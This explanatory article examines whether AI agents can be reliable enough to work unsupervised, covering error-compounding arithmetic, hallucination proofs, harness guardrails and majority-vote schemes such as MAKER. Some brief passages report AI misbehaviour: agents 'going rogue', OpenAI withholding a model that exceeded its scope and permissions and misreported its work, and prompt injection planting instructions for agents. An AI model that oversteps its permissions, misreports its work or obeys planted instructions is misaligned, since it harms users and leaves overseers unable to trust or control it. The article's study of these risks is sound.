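# Can AI agents be trusted to work on their own, and how to judge progress toward it

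## The dispute and its terms

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, a code runner or an email account. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent keeps acting until it finishes the job or hits a limit. The large AI companies all released agents in 2025, and people now use them for programming, customer service, research and errands on the web. People still disagree about how far an agent can be left to work alone. The skeptical view is that dependable autonomy is far off, or that systems built like today's will never reach it. The incremental view is that fixes will accumulate until agents get there. Both sides use words like "reliable" and "autonomous" loosely, and some of the disagreement goes away once those words are defined, which an ordinary job is enough to do.

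### One job, step by step

Researchers have tested AI agents on simulated customer-service tasks, such as moving a passenger's flight from Thursday to Friday, since *τ-bench* (2024). They were still doing so in November 2026, when *AppSci-Bench* (2026) reused the airline cases from *τ-bench*'s successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025).

The agent's language model reads a text and writes a continuation. A program around it, which developers call a harness, does everything else. The harness first assembles a prompt from the airline's rules, a list of tools with descriptions, and the passenger's opening message, which may be as short as "I need to change my flight." The model then writes either a message to the person or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and the inputs for it. Bolin (2026) explains these two kinds of output for OpenAI's coding agent in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

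Here the model first outputs a message asking for the passenger's customer number. Once it has the number, it outputs a call to get_user_details, one of several tools that *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists for the airline job. The harness runs the call against the airline's database, adds the customer's record to the end of the prompt, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model then calls search_direct_flight, and the harness adds Friday's flights to the prompt in the same way. The rules in *τ²-Bench* now require the agent to list the details of the change and get an explicit yes before it changes the booking. The passenger agrees, the model outputs the call that changes the reservation, and the harness writes the change to the database. The model then outputs a confirmation with no tool call, which ends the loop. The same rules require the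 agent to refuse requests that break airline policy, and to transfer the passenger to a human when a request is outside its powers.

Any pass through the loop can go wrong, and each pass builds on what earlier ones left in the prompt. If the agent searches the wrong date, it offers the passenger the wrong flights, and a passenger who agrees too quickly ends up with the wrong booking. But the model can only request an action, and the harness determines whether it happens. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1* (2026) describes this division of labour well. The harness is therefore an obvious place for developers to put guardrails, the limits and checks that stop a bad request before it takes effect.

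In *AppSci-Bench*, the agent succeeds if the database ends in exactly the state that a reference solution produces and the passenger has received every fact the case requires. A language model also judges whether the agent followed the airline's rules, but this doesn't affect the score, so an agent that made the right change without getting the passenger's yes would pass. *τ-bench* also uses only cases in which the rules allow one correct outcome. That makes rebooking a checkable task, one whose result a program can verify easily and automatically. Real passengers' requests are less clear-cut, and much of the work people would like to hand over to agents can't be checked this way.

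### Capability, reliability and autonomy

Capability is what an agent can do at least some of the time. An agent that has rebooked one flight correctly has shown that it is capable of rebooking flights, and a demonstration can show little more than that.

Reliability is how consistently the agent does what it can do, across repeated runs and changed conditions. *New Paper*, the post in which Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan introduced their research on agent reliability, compares a reliable agent to a reliable coworker, who gets the same job right today and tomorrow, copes with imperfect conditions, admits to being unsure, and makes mistakes that someone can fix. For the airline, that means an agent that still succeeds when the passenger words the request oddly or the flight search times out, and whose worst mistake is a wrong seat. A single success rate does not measure these qualities separately.

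Autonomy is how far an agent acts without a person approving or checking its steps. People largely choose how much autonomy an agent has. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users click "approve" so often that they stop paying attention to what they approve. Users can also turn these requests off entirely, which gives the agent more autonomy without making it more reliable.

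Practice is more mixed than either setting suggests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions, found Claude Code working alone for longer stretches. The longest sessions ran past forty minutes, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, and experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted more often, so they were still supervising, in a different way. Supervisors can also be out of sight. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, said in Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), a podcast interview, that remote operators back up driverless taxis from somewhere passengers can't see, though he added that he didn't know the details of how any one company does it. An agent said to "run by itself" may therefore still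 have a person supervising it.

An agent has trustworthy autonomy for a stated kind of task if it can do that task unchecked while its ordinary failures and its severe failures each stay below a stated rate. A severe failure is one whose harm is large or cannot be undone. The definition needs two rates because overall accuracy doesn't show how severe the failures are. Suppose an airline's agent handles 10,000 rebookings a day and gets 99% of them right, leaving 100 bad bookings. If those are all wrong seats, a help desk can fix them and the airline may well be content. If ten of them are cancelled tickets for people already at the gate, the airline won't be content, even though the agent is still 99% accurate.

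Whether AI agents can be trusted has no general answer, because it depends on the task and the accuracy it requires. Rabanser and colleagues contrast a coding assistant that sometimes suggests a bad variable name, which is annoying, with an agent that runs an industrial plant erratically. For high-stakes unsupervised work, they would want somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before they stopped worrying about how the agent behaves when it fails.

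### Three kinds of skeptic

Vishal Sikka, of the AI company Vianai Systems, and Varin Sikka, of Stanford University, make the most sweeping claim. In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue from the mathematics of computation that a language model cannot correctly carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity, and that a second language model cannot reliably check the first one's work. If they are right, more training will not help with those tasks. However, their claim applies only to language models on their own. They grant that several models together can do more than one, and they point to composite systems that constrain a model with more rigorous methods, citing Vianai among the examples. The rebooking agent already uses a database for part of its work, so it is not a language model alone.

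Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, thinks today's agents are built on the wrong kind of design. Marcus (2025), in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, argues that these systems mimic the words people use while completing tasks, without understanding what it means to delete a database or invent a calendar entry. The mimicry sometimes fails, and a job with many steps gives it many chances to fail. His remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit symbols and rules, with a model of the world at its core. He expects agents to save people enormous amounts of time one day, but doubts that those agents will run on language models.

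By October 2026, after press reports of incidents involving Anthropic's agents and earlier ones at OpenAI, Marcus wanted the US government to act. *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026) called for a temporary recall of such agents until their makers can fix them, as the government might recall a car with defective brakes. A temporary recall suggests that the agents can be repaired, but the 2025 essay suggests that the repair is a different machine. Marcus has also proposed a milder measure, which makes sense whichever design prevails. In PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, he called for industry standards that evolve over time, as in finance, where a firm that ignores best practice is in violation.

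Writing with Stephan Rabanser, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that reliability is a separate property from capability, that it has improved much more slowly, and that it will keep holding back the use of agents unless developers work on it directly. They expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the one before, so going from 99% to 99.9% reliability takes about as much effort as going from 90% to 99%. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach the reliability that high-stakes work needs, but they offer no proof that it is impossible and do not call for a new kind of machine.

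They also list ways they could be wrong. Reliability might stop mattering once accuracy is high enough, or it might be improving quickly in calendar time even though it is improving more slowly than capability. They leave open what they consider the biggest question, which is whether general methods such as more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) will improve every weak point together or whether each will need its own painstaking work. New measurements could overturn this position more easily than the other two skeptical positions.

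### Karpathy's decade

Karpathy sits between the camps. In October 2025 he told Patel that this would be the decade of agents, not the "year of agents" the industry was talking about. By "agent" he meant something like an employee or intern you would hire. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that this standard was more demanding than the usual one. A day earlier, Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents under a different definition.

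Karpathy's reasons were that agents could not remember what someone had told them, were poor at using a computer, and lacked the intelligence for an employee's work. He calls himself an optimist, and he thought these problems were tractable but difficult. He said the figure of ten years came from intuition, after some fifteen years of watching predictions in the field. Self-driving had shaped that intuition. He described a "march of nines", in which each further nine of reliability takes as much work as getting from 90% to 99%. He reckoned that his team at Tesla gained two or three nines in about five years. Rabanser and colleagues expect almost exactly the same pattern for agents.

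In November 2025 Karpathy still wrote about 80% of his code by hand, but in December agents wrote 80% of it. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026) treats this as a dramatic reversal, which it was in terms of capability. In the same article, though, he advises anyone whose code matters to watch agents "like a hawk", because they make wrong assumptions and build on them without checking. A month later, in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* (2026), he still said humans have to supply judgment and oversight, among other things. Agents that need that much watching are useful, but they are some way from the employee he described in October. Karpathy has since joined Anthropic, as Business Standard's *OpenAI founding member Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic for research* reports,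 so he now has a stake in the dispute.

### The incremental view

AI labs are the most openly optimistic. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) that new releases had taken models from doing about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80%. He expects models to remain better at some tasks than others, but within a couple of years he expects even their weakest abilities to be good enough for almost any intellectual work done on a computer. Marcus replies in the same article that people have told him for 25 years that a little more data would solve the problem next year.

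Engineers who build agents tend to put the case more modestly, and I think more persuasively, in terms of particular repairs.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* gives a small example from the company's work on a coding agent. The model made mistakes with relative file paths, which depend on the folder the agent is in, once the agent had left its starting folder. Engineers changed the tool to accept only full paths, and those mistakes stopped without the model needing a deeper understanding of folders. Claude Code's auto mode, which automatically screens actions so that users need not approve each one, is a larger fix of the same kind. Supporters of the incremental view expect that enough such changes, together with better models, will bring failures below the rate acceptable for a given job.

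Tudor Achim, chief executive of the mathematical AI company Harmonic, agrees with the skeptics that language models will go on making things up, but he relies on a checker to catch it. Harmonic's system writes its mathematics in Lean, a language in which a conventional program can verify every step of a proof, so a false proof fails however convincing it sounds. This is a strong answer wherever a checker exists, but it is less useful for tasks that lack one, such as negotiating with a supplier.

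### Where the camps agree

Nobody in this dispute expects agents to stop making errors. Anthropic's engineers warn that an agent's errors can compound, and they recommend guardrails and extensive testing in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do no harm. The Sikkas see promise in composite systems, and Marcus wants enforceable standards. Rabanser and colleagues want companies to consider reliability thresholds before release, much as aviation requires certification. Willison, writing in August 2026, thought auto mode safer than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, though it still lets some damaging actions through. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent reads and gets the agent to follow them.

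A highly capable model can still fail to keep to its scope and permissions, and fail to tell users what work it has done. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said this was because the model fell short on both counts, according to Infostart's *Leállították az új AI bevezetését, ijesztő dolgok derültek ki* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

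Skeptics and incrementalists disagree about how far guardrails can reduce failures, especially in work that no program can check. Skeptics expect new failures, some of them severe, to keep appearing as old ones are fixed. Incrementalists expect fixes to prevent more than the specific failures that prompted them, and several imperfect safeguards together to catch most of what any one of them misses.

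In December 2026 agents finish software tasks that take skilled people a day or more, answer customers, sort email and run errands on websites. Many people encounter them inside products they already use. Forristal's *The AI graveyard* recounts how OpenAI closed its stand-alone web agent, Operator, and its Atlas browser and moved their features into ChatGPT. Users are hard to count because someone can rely on an agent without having chosen one. In January Karpathy guessed that a double-digit percentage of engineers were changing how they work in the same way he was, while public awareness of the change was still in the low single digits.

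## Arguments that reliable agents are impossible

A proof that no agent can ever be reliable would settle the dispute without any measurement. Three arguments come close to such a proof. They concern the amount of computation a language model does, the way small errors build up over a long job, and hallucination, which is when a model states something false as if it were fact. Each starts from something true about language models, and each would seriously undermine the case for reliable agents if it also applied to the agents people use.

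### Tasks that need too much computation

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its output one token at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers, a design that compares every token with every other. Sikka and Sikka start from the amount of computation this takes. For an input of N tokens, each represented as a list of d numbers, a transformer does roughly N²·d operations, however easy or hard the question is. A small Llama model they tested ran 109,243,372,873 operations on any input of 17 tokens, whether it was a question about renewable energy or an algebra problem.

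Some tasks need more operations than that. In 1965 Hartmanis and Stearns proved that, roughly, a computer with enough extra time can solve problems that no computer can solve in less time (the time hierarchy theorem). Sikka and Sikka conclude that if a prompt contains a task of size n that takes n³ operations or more, with n smaller than N, then a language model or an agent built on one "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response." They also count a correct answer reached by luck as a hallucination.

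Sikka and Sikka's examples are less convincing than the theorem behind them. In one, a model must list every string of k tokens that can be made from a set of n tokens. There are n^k of these, so with two tokens and k = 20 the list has 1,048,576 entries. Writing the list takes a lot of computation, but the model does a new round of computation for every token it writes, so its total computation grows with the length of the list. They also say that a model can't work out how many such strings there are, although the answer is n^k.

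Another example is multiplying two matrices, or grids of numbers. If each grid has n rows and n columns, the schoolbook method takes about n³ operations. A prompt that contains both grids has at least 2n² tokens, so by the paper's own formula, N²·d, the model performs at least 4n⁴·d operations, which is more than the multiplication needs.

In the example that matters most for agents, one agent plans a route through 20 cities and a second has to confirm that no shorter route exists. Comparing the plan with every alternative means going through 19!/2 routes, or roughly 6 × 10¹⁶, which no model could do token by token. This shows that agents can't verify each other's work by brute force, but Sikka and Sikka infer that agents in general can't verify it at all. A standard algorithm solves the 20-city case in a few hundred million operations, which a laptop can do in seconds. Most of the checks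 agents need are also far easier than this one. Confirming that a route is under 500 kilometres takes 20 additions, and confirming that a passenger's booking has moved to Friday takes one database query.

The general argument fails because it applies the limit on operations for one token to a whole answer. Reading the prompt and producing the next token takes N²·d operations, but a model that writes T tokens does roughly (N + T)²·d operations in total. The prompt doesn't determine T, so the argument lacks the upper limit on total operations that it needs to apply the time hierarchy theorem.

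Two years before the Sikkas' paper, Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that a transformer with t extra tokens of reasoning can carry out t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. If its length can grow as a fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time, including matrix multiplication. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), transformers with no limit on the length of their reasoning can simulate any Turing machine.

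These proofs are about what an idealised transformer could compute, and training may never produce one. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that so many passes through a large model would probably be impractical. But proving the task impossible would require showing that no transformer could do it, and they showed that one could. The Sikkas' intuition is sound for a model that has to answer immediately. Under standard conjectures, such a model can't reliably tell whether two points in a large network are connected.

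A version of the time hierarchy theorem holds for reasoning. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that transformers can solve more problems when the number of reasoning steps grows even slightly faster with input length n, such as n^1.01 instead of n. Transformers therefore can't solve some problems within any given fixed budget of steps, and the same is true of any computer.

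Sikka and Sikka anticipated the objection about reasoning models and gave two replies. The first is that the basic operation still has the same complexity, which is true of each token but not of the total computation. The second is that the token budget is far too small for many complex tasks, which is a fair practical point. They support it with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs that reasoning models fail to solve once it gets large enough. With n disks the puzzle takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 20 disks need more than a million. But a model doesn't need to write those out one at a time, because a program of about ten lines can print them.

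An agent can write and run that program. The model outputs a few hundred tokens of code, and the harness runs it on an ordinary processor, which does the exponential part. Each pass through the agent's loop also adds new computation, and the growing prompt serves as memory. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models together can do more than one, and it's hard to see why ten models could exceed the limit if one model called ten times couldn't. Their theorem mentions agents, but their proof covers only the arithmetic inside the model.

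Even if the theorem held for agents, it would explain little about how they go wrong, because they can fail at tasks that require almost no computation, such as rebooking a flight or leaving a database unchanged.

### Errors that compound

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a simpler argument in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard. He assumed that each token a model produces has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks toward zero as n grows. On his slide, he described the problem as "not fixable (without a major redesign)." The redesign he favours is a system that plans by predicting the effects of its actions with a learned model of the world. He was still calling today's language models "doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun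 calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

The same arithmetic applies to the steps of an agent's job. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, 100 steps all succeed with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. Over 1,000 steps, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. To finish 1,000 steps 99% of the time, an agent would need an error rate per step, e, that satisfies (1 − e)^1000 = 0.99, which is about one error in 100,000 steps.

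Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula around to ask how long a job an agent can do. If p is the chance of getting one step right and s the success rate someone wants for the whole job, the longest job is ln(s)/ln(p) steps. Rounded, that gives:

| Errors per step | Longest job at 50% success | Longest job at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 steps | 1 step |
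| 1 in 1,000 | 690 steps | 10 steps |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 steps | 100 steps |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 steps | 1,000 steps |

Skeptics can point to the table's right-hand column, where an agent that finishes a 690-step job half the time can be trusted with only ten steps. Incrementalists can reply that every tenfold cut in the error rate lets an agent do jobs ten times as long with the same reliability, so improvements that look tiny on a short test can be large in practice. If each cut takes about as much work as the last, as Karpathy and the Princeton group expect, progress will be slow, but the formula doesn't imply that it has to stop, because (1 − e)^n stays above zero for any job of finite length.

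The formula also assumes that the error rate is the same at every step, that errors are independent of one another, and that no error can be repaired (Miranda, 2026, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*). As Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

Allowing for repair makes the biggest difference. Suppose an agent goes wrong on 1% of steps, but then has a 50% chance at each later step of finding and fixing the mistake. With error rate e and repair rate r, the chance that it is on track at the end of a long job settles at r/(e + r). Here that is 0.5/0.51, or 98%, whether the job takes 100 steps or 10,000. With a repair rate of 5%, it is 83%. Miranda proposed testing whether this sort of model fits the behaviour of language models paired with a proof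 checker, but had no results to report in May 2026.

An early reply to LeCun, in the LessWrong discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, argued that models can already write down a wrong estimate while reasoning, revise it, and finish with the right answer. Newer proofs that errors compound tend to assume that such corrections can't happen. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures errors in a way that never lets later tokens undo an earlier one. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) derives exponential decay for one long unbroken run, but also finds that splitting the work into segments with resets suppresses the build-up of errors.

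Some critics dispute the constant error rate instead. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that only a small share of tokens, around 9% by one measurement, depends on distant context, and that nearly all the risk of error is in those tokens. Concentrating the errors doesn't by itself make a correct answer more likely. A uniform 1% error rate gives a 100-token answer a 37% chance of being right, and if the same average number of errors falls entirely on nine key tokens, the chance is about 35%. Reliability would fall more slowly with length if, as they also hypothesize, the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. That's plausible, since a longer report doesn't necessarily contain proportionally more decisions, but they haven't measured it, and they describe their paper as a synthesis.

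Relaxing the assumptions can also make things worse. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied the plan and all the knowledge needed, so the models could fail only in carrying it out. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but the accuracy of even the best of the first group they tested, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the job went on.

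To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers. With a fully correct record, very large models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. As the researchers planted more wrong answers in the record, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even though the next addition was no harder than before. They call this self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake. Larger models were no less prone to it. LeCun's assumption that errors are independent is therefore wrong here, but in a way that supports his argument, because earlier errors make later ones more likely.

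The effect disappeared in Qwen3's thinking models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to reason before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Thinking also let models do longer jobs in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not manage more than six additions without reasoning, while its thinking counterpart, R1, managed over 100. At a success rate of at least 80%, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. By the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. That is still ten times too many for 99% success over 1,000 steps, and these steps were additions with a plan provided. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world jobs.

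Self-conditioning also seems to occur in more realistic work. In a review of annotated records of failed agent runs, roughly 20% of the failures on one benchmark and 48% on another were judged to look like it.

Later experiments have also found that errors persist, along with some simple ways to interrupt them. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave a small Qwen3 model, with thinking switched off, a 400-step record-keeping job that included a running count. The model never miscounted over 8,000 steps. But when Serval added 10 to the count partway through, the model carried the wrong number forward in all 20 runs. When Serval put a line with the true count before each later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. The reminder had to come from a source outside the model that had the correct count. For the rebooking agent, the airline's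 database could provide the correct information.

Most harnesses add a failed tool call and its error message to the prompt. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that this made six small models more likely to repeat the mistake. When there were four possible calls, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 6% to 54%. Replacing the text of the failed call with a description of what went wrong removed about three-quarters of the effect. Deleting the failed attempt altogether made exact repeats more common, because it put the model back in the situation that had produced the mistake. The largest of these models had 1.7 billion parameters, so the numbers may not carry over to leading models. But Gumaan also cites an estimate by Yang (2026), from a benchmark of real programming problems, that error rates are about seven times higher when a failed attempt is still in the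 prompt. A retry's chance of success therefore depends on the failures before it. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that earlier errors also lower later accuracy within single long answers, even after accounting for length.

Teaching a model to recover from its mistakes isn't easy. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted artificial mistakes into chains of reasoning and trained models to correct them. Performance barely improved, and a model that caught its own error often repeated it. They think this helps explain why reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on the mistakes it really makes, has worked better. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, adds that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by rechecking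 it without outside information. It also discusses a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which they are worse at finding. So the repair rate probably depends heavily on what the agent can check its work against.

For some errors, the repair rate is zero no matter what the agent checks. An agent can rerun a failed search, but it can't unsend an email. If it cancels a passenger's ticket at the gate, the passenger misses the flight. LeCun's formula applies in full to these errors, with e as the rate of irreversible mistakes alone. At one such mistake in 10,000 steps, about 90% of 1,000-step jobs would finish without one, which is far too low if the mistake is a deleted database. The compounding argument is strongest for these errors, although the harness can lower e by blocking the most dangerous actions or holding them for approval.

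### Hallucination that never goes away

Marcus claims in *AI agents hype versus reality redux* that nobody can build reliable agents without solving hallucination. If this is true and hallucination is inevitable, reliable agents are impossible.

Researchers have published several proofs that hallucination is inevitable, but they don't all define it the same way. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in Kalai and Vempala's influential 2024 framework, a model hallucinates if it can produce any statement, true or not, that is missing from the source of its training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it stated a true fact that Wikipedia lacks. Other proofs use a diagonal argument, which constructs, for any given model, a question that the model gets wrong. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) cautions against drawing practical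 conclusions from these proofs too quickly. The existence of one such question reveals very little about how often a model will be wrong in practical use.

A more useful analysis comes from three OpenAI researchers and a colleague at Georgia Tech. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, divide the plausible responses to a question into valid ones and errors. They then turn a language model into a classifier, which labels a response valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If that classifier can't separate true responses from false ones, the model must be giving too much probability to false ones, and so it will sometimes produce them. In symbols:

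error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V|/|E| is the number of valid responses divided by the number of errors, which is tiny when a question has one right answer and hundreds of wrong ones. δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, meaning how far its probabilities depart from the real frequencies in its training text.

No pattern connects people's names with their birthdays, for example, so a model can only learn a birthday from its training data. For each person, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Kalai and colleagues show that the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data sets a rough minimum for the error rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contain no mistakes.

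The proof depends on δ being small. That is a fair assumption for a base model, one fresh from its initial training on a large body of text, because that training rewards accurate probabilities. It may not hold after further training. Kalai and colleagues head one passage "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models" and give a counterexample. A system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it answered only sums and the stored questions, and output "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be useless for most purposes, but it is enough to disprove the claim that all models must hallucinate.

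The counterexample works because a model can avoid asserting falsehoods without being right about everything. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research, says that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. A model can still decline those questions, and it can decline the Sikkas' oversized tasks too. Kalai and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message that no computer can feasibly crack, where "I don't know" is a good answer.

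Kalai and colleagues argue that finished models still make things up because of how developers grade them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores better on average by guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for declining. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises a model's expected score only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

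It is uncertain how much of the problem this would solve. OpenAI reports that on one factual test, its gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong, while the older o4-mini declined 1% and got 75% wrong. That is a big improvement, but 26% is still a lot of errors. A model can withhold doubtful answers only if it can identify them.

Declining is also a bigger drawback for an agent than for a chatbot. An airline's agent that passes half its customers to the help desk may do no damage, but it isn't working alone on those bookings. The airline is usually still better off with these ordinary failures than with the severe ones they might prevent. Marcus's premise is therefore too strong, because an agent can be reliable even if its model sometimes hallucinates, provided the falsehoods rarely turn into actions. The agent can also look up Friday's flights, so it doesn't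 have to recall many of the arbitrary facts that the proof is about, though it may still misreport what it finds.

### The model and the system around it

All three arguments identify real limits on a model working unaided, but those limits don't automatically apply to a system that also has a code runner, a database, a way to undo mistakes and a person to hand difficult cases to. The harness, meaning the software around a model, can make a visible difference even with the newest models. *ExeWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models build simulated 3D worlds in code, tested several models with and without a coding agent's harness. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score fell to about a fifth of its starting level by 13 steps when it worked alone, but inside OpenAI's Codex it held up better than any other system tested. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 dropped sharply at around five steps when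 it worked alone and more gradually inside Claude Code, where it still ended at about a fifth of its starting level. A harness can slow the decline without stopping it, so only evidence about whole systems can show whether enough of these additions would make an agent trustworthy.

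## How small fixes could add up

Computer memory chips and data links sometimes flip a bit, and error-correcting codes repair the damage before anyone notices. The strongest version of the incremental view is that engineers can treat agents the same way, by accepting that the model will keep making errors and building a system around it that catches nearly all of them. Each fix removes some kinds of failure but not others, and each has a downside.

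The 1,000-step job with a 1% chance of error at each step can show how much each fix helps. Without any fixes, an agent completes the job correctly about 0.004% of the time.

### Small steps and repeated votes

Developers can split a job so that a fresh call to the model handles each step and sees only what that step needs. This removes failures that come from a long, cluttered record, including the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found. Splitting a job doesn't always use more tokens. *From Atomic to Agentic* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical ability, reports that a strong model often needed a budget of more than 20,000 tokens to attempt a hard competition problem in one go, and sometimes still ran out. Many such problems took two to four steps of about 4,000 tokens each when split, though this observation was preliminary.

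Splitting alone doesn't rescue the 1,000-step job. If each isolated step still fails 1% of the time, the job still succeeds 0.004% of the time. But small steps have short answers, and a program can easily compare several short answers to the same question and take the majority. With three answers, a step goes wrong only if at least two of them are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. Over 1,000 steps that gives:

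| Answers per step | Job succeeds if errors are independent | Job succeeds if all voters share a tenth of their errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 74% | 29% |
| 5 | 99% | 37% |
| 7 | 99.97% | 37% |

The middle column is about the best argument for the incremental view. With the same model, using five answers per step raised the chance of finishing the job from almost none to nearly certain.

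The right-hand column shows the effect of a shared failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once, so their protection doesn't multiply. Here, a shared failure is a step on which every voter is wrong. If a tenth of the errors are shared, 0.1% of steps go wrong no matter how many votes the system collects, and the chance of getting through 1,000 steps without an error is 0.999^1000, or 37%. For the job to succeed 99% of the time, no more than about one error in a thousand could be shared.

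### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested voting on a far longer task, the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each move shifts one disk, and a larger disk may never go on top of a smaller one. Leading models working alone usually manage five or six disks, and beyond that their success rate drops sharply to zero.

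Their system, MAKER, made a separate call to the model for every move. Each prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position and a method for solving the puzzle. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model was to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it was to make the only legal move that didn't involve the smallest disk. The model had to give the move and the resulting position, and both went into the next prompt. The researchers chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without special reasoning training, because it provided the reliability they needed at the lowest cost of the proprietary models.

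For each move, MAKER collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose each answer is right with probability p and, as the worst case, all wrong answers agree with one another. The right answer then reaches a lead of k votes first with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

and the chance of getting all s steps right is that number to the power s. In the 1,000-step example, a lead of two votes gives 90% and a lead of three gives 99.9%. Since voting stops as soon as one answer is far enough ahead, the average step needs only about 3.06 answers. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost grows only a little faster than the job itself.

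MAKER also threw out suspect answers before counting votes. It rejected any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because early tests had suggested that both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. The error rate was on the order of one in 1,000 for shorter answers but about one in ten for those longer than roughly 700 tokens. Long answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much. The filter helped mainly by reducing the number of moves on which the first two answers were both wrong, since voting handles those errors worst.

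The system solved the puzzle without any mistakes. It needed at least three answers per move, which took over three million calls to the model. Giving each call more steps would have made voting much more expensive, because two long answers rarely match in every detail. By the researchers' formula, assuming the same winning margin, the 1,000-step job would cost about 2.7 times as much with 100 steps per call as with one, and about 23,000 times as much if each call attempted the whole job.

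One move needed 18 votes. In some of the answers, the model had read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, so it took disk 14 to be on top instead of disk 2 and moved disk 13 there. These wrong answers gave different resulting positions, so their votes were split, and the right answer eventually won. Meyerson and colleagues found a few other steps with unusually high error rates for no apparent reason. They suggest rewording the prompt between votes so that one bad phrasing can't affect every vote.

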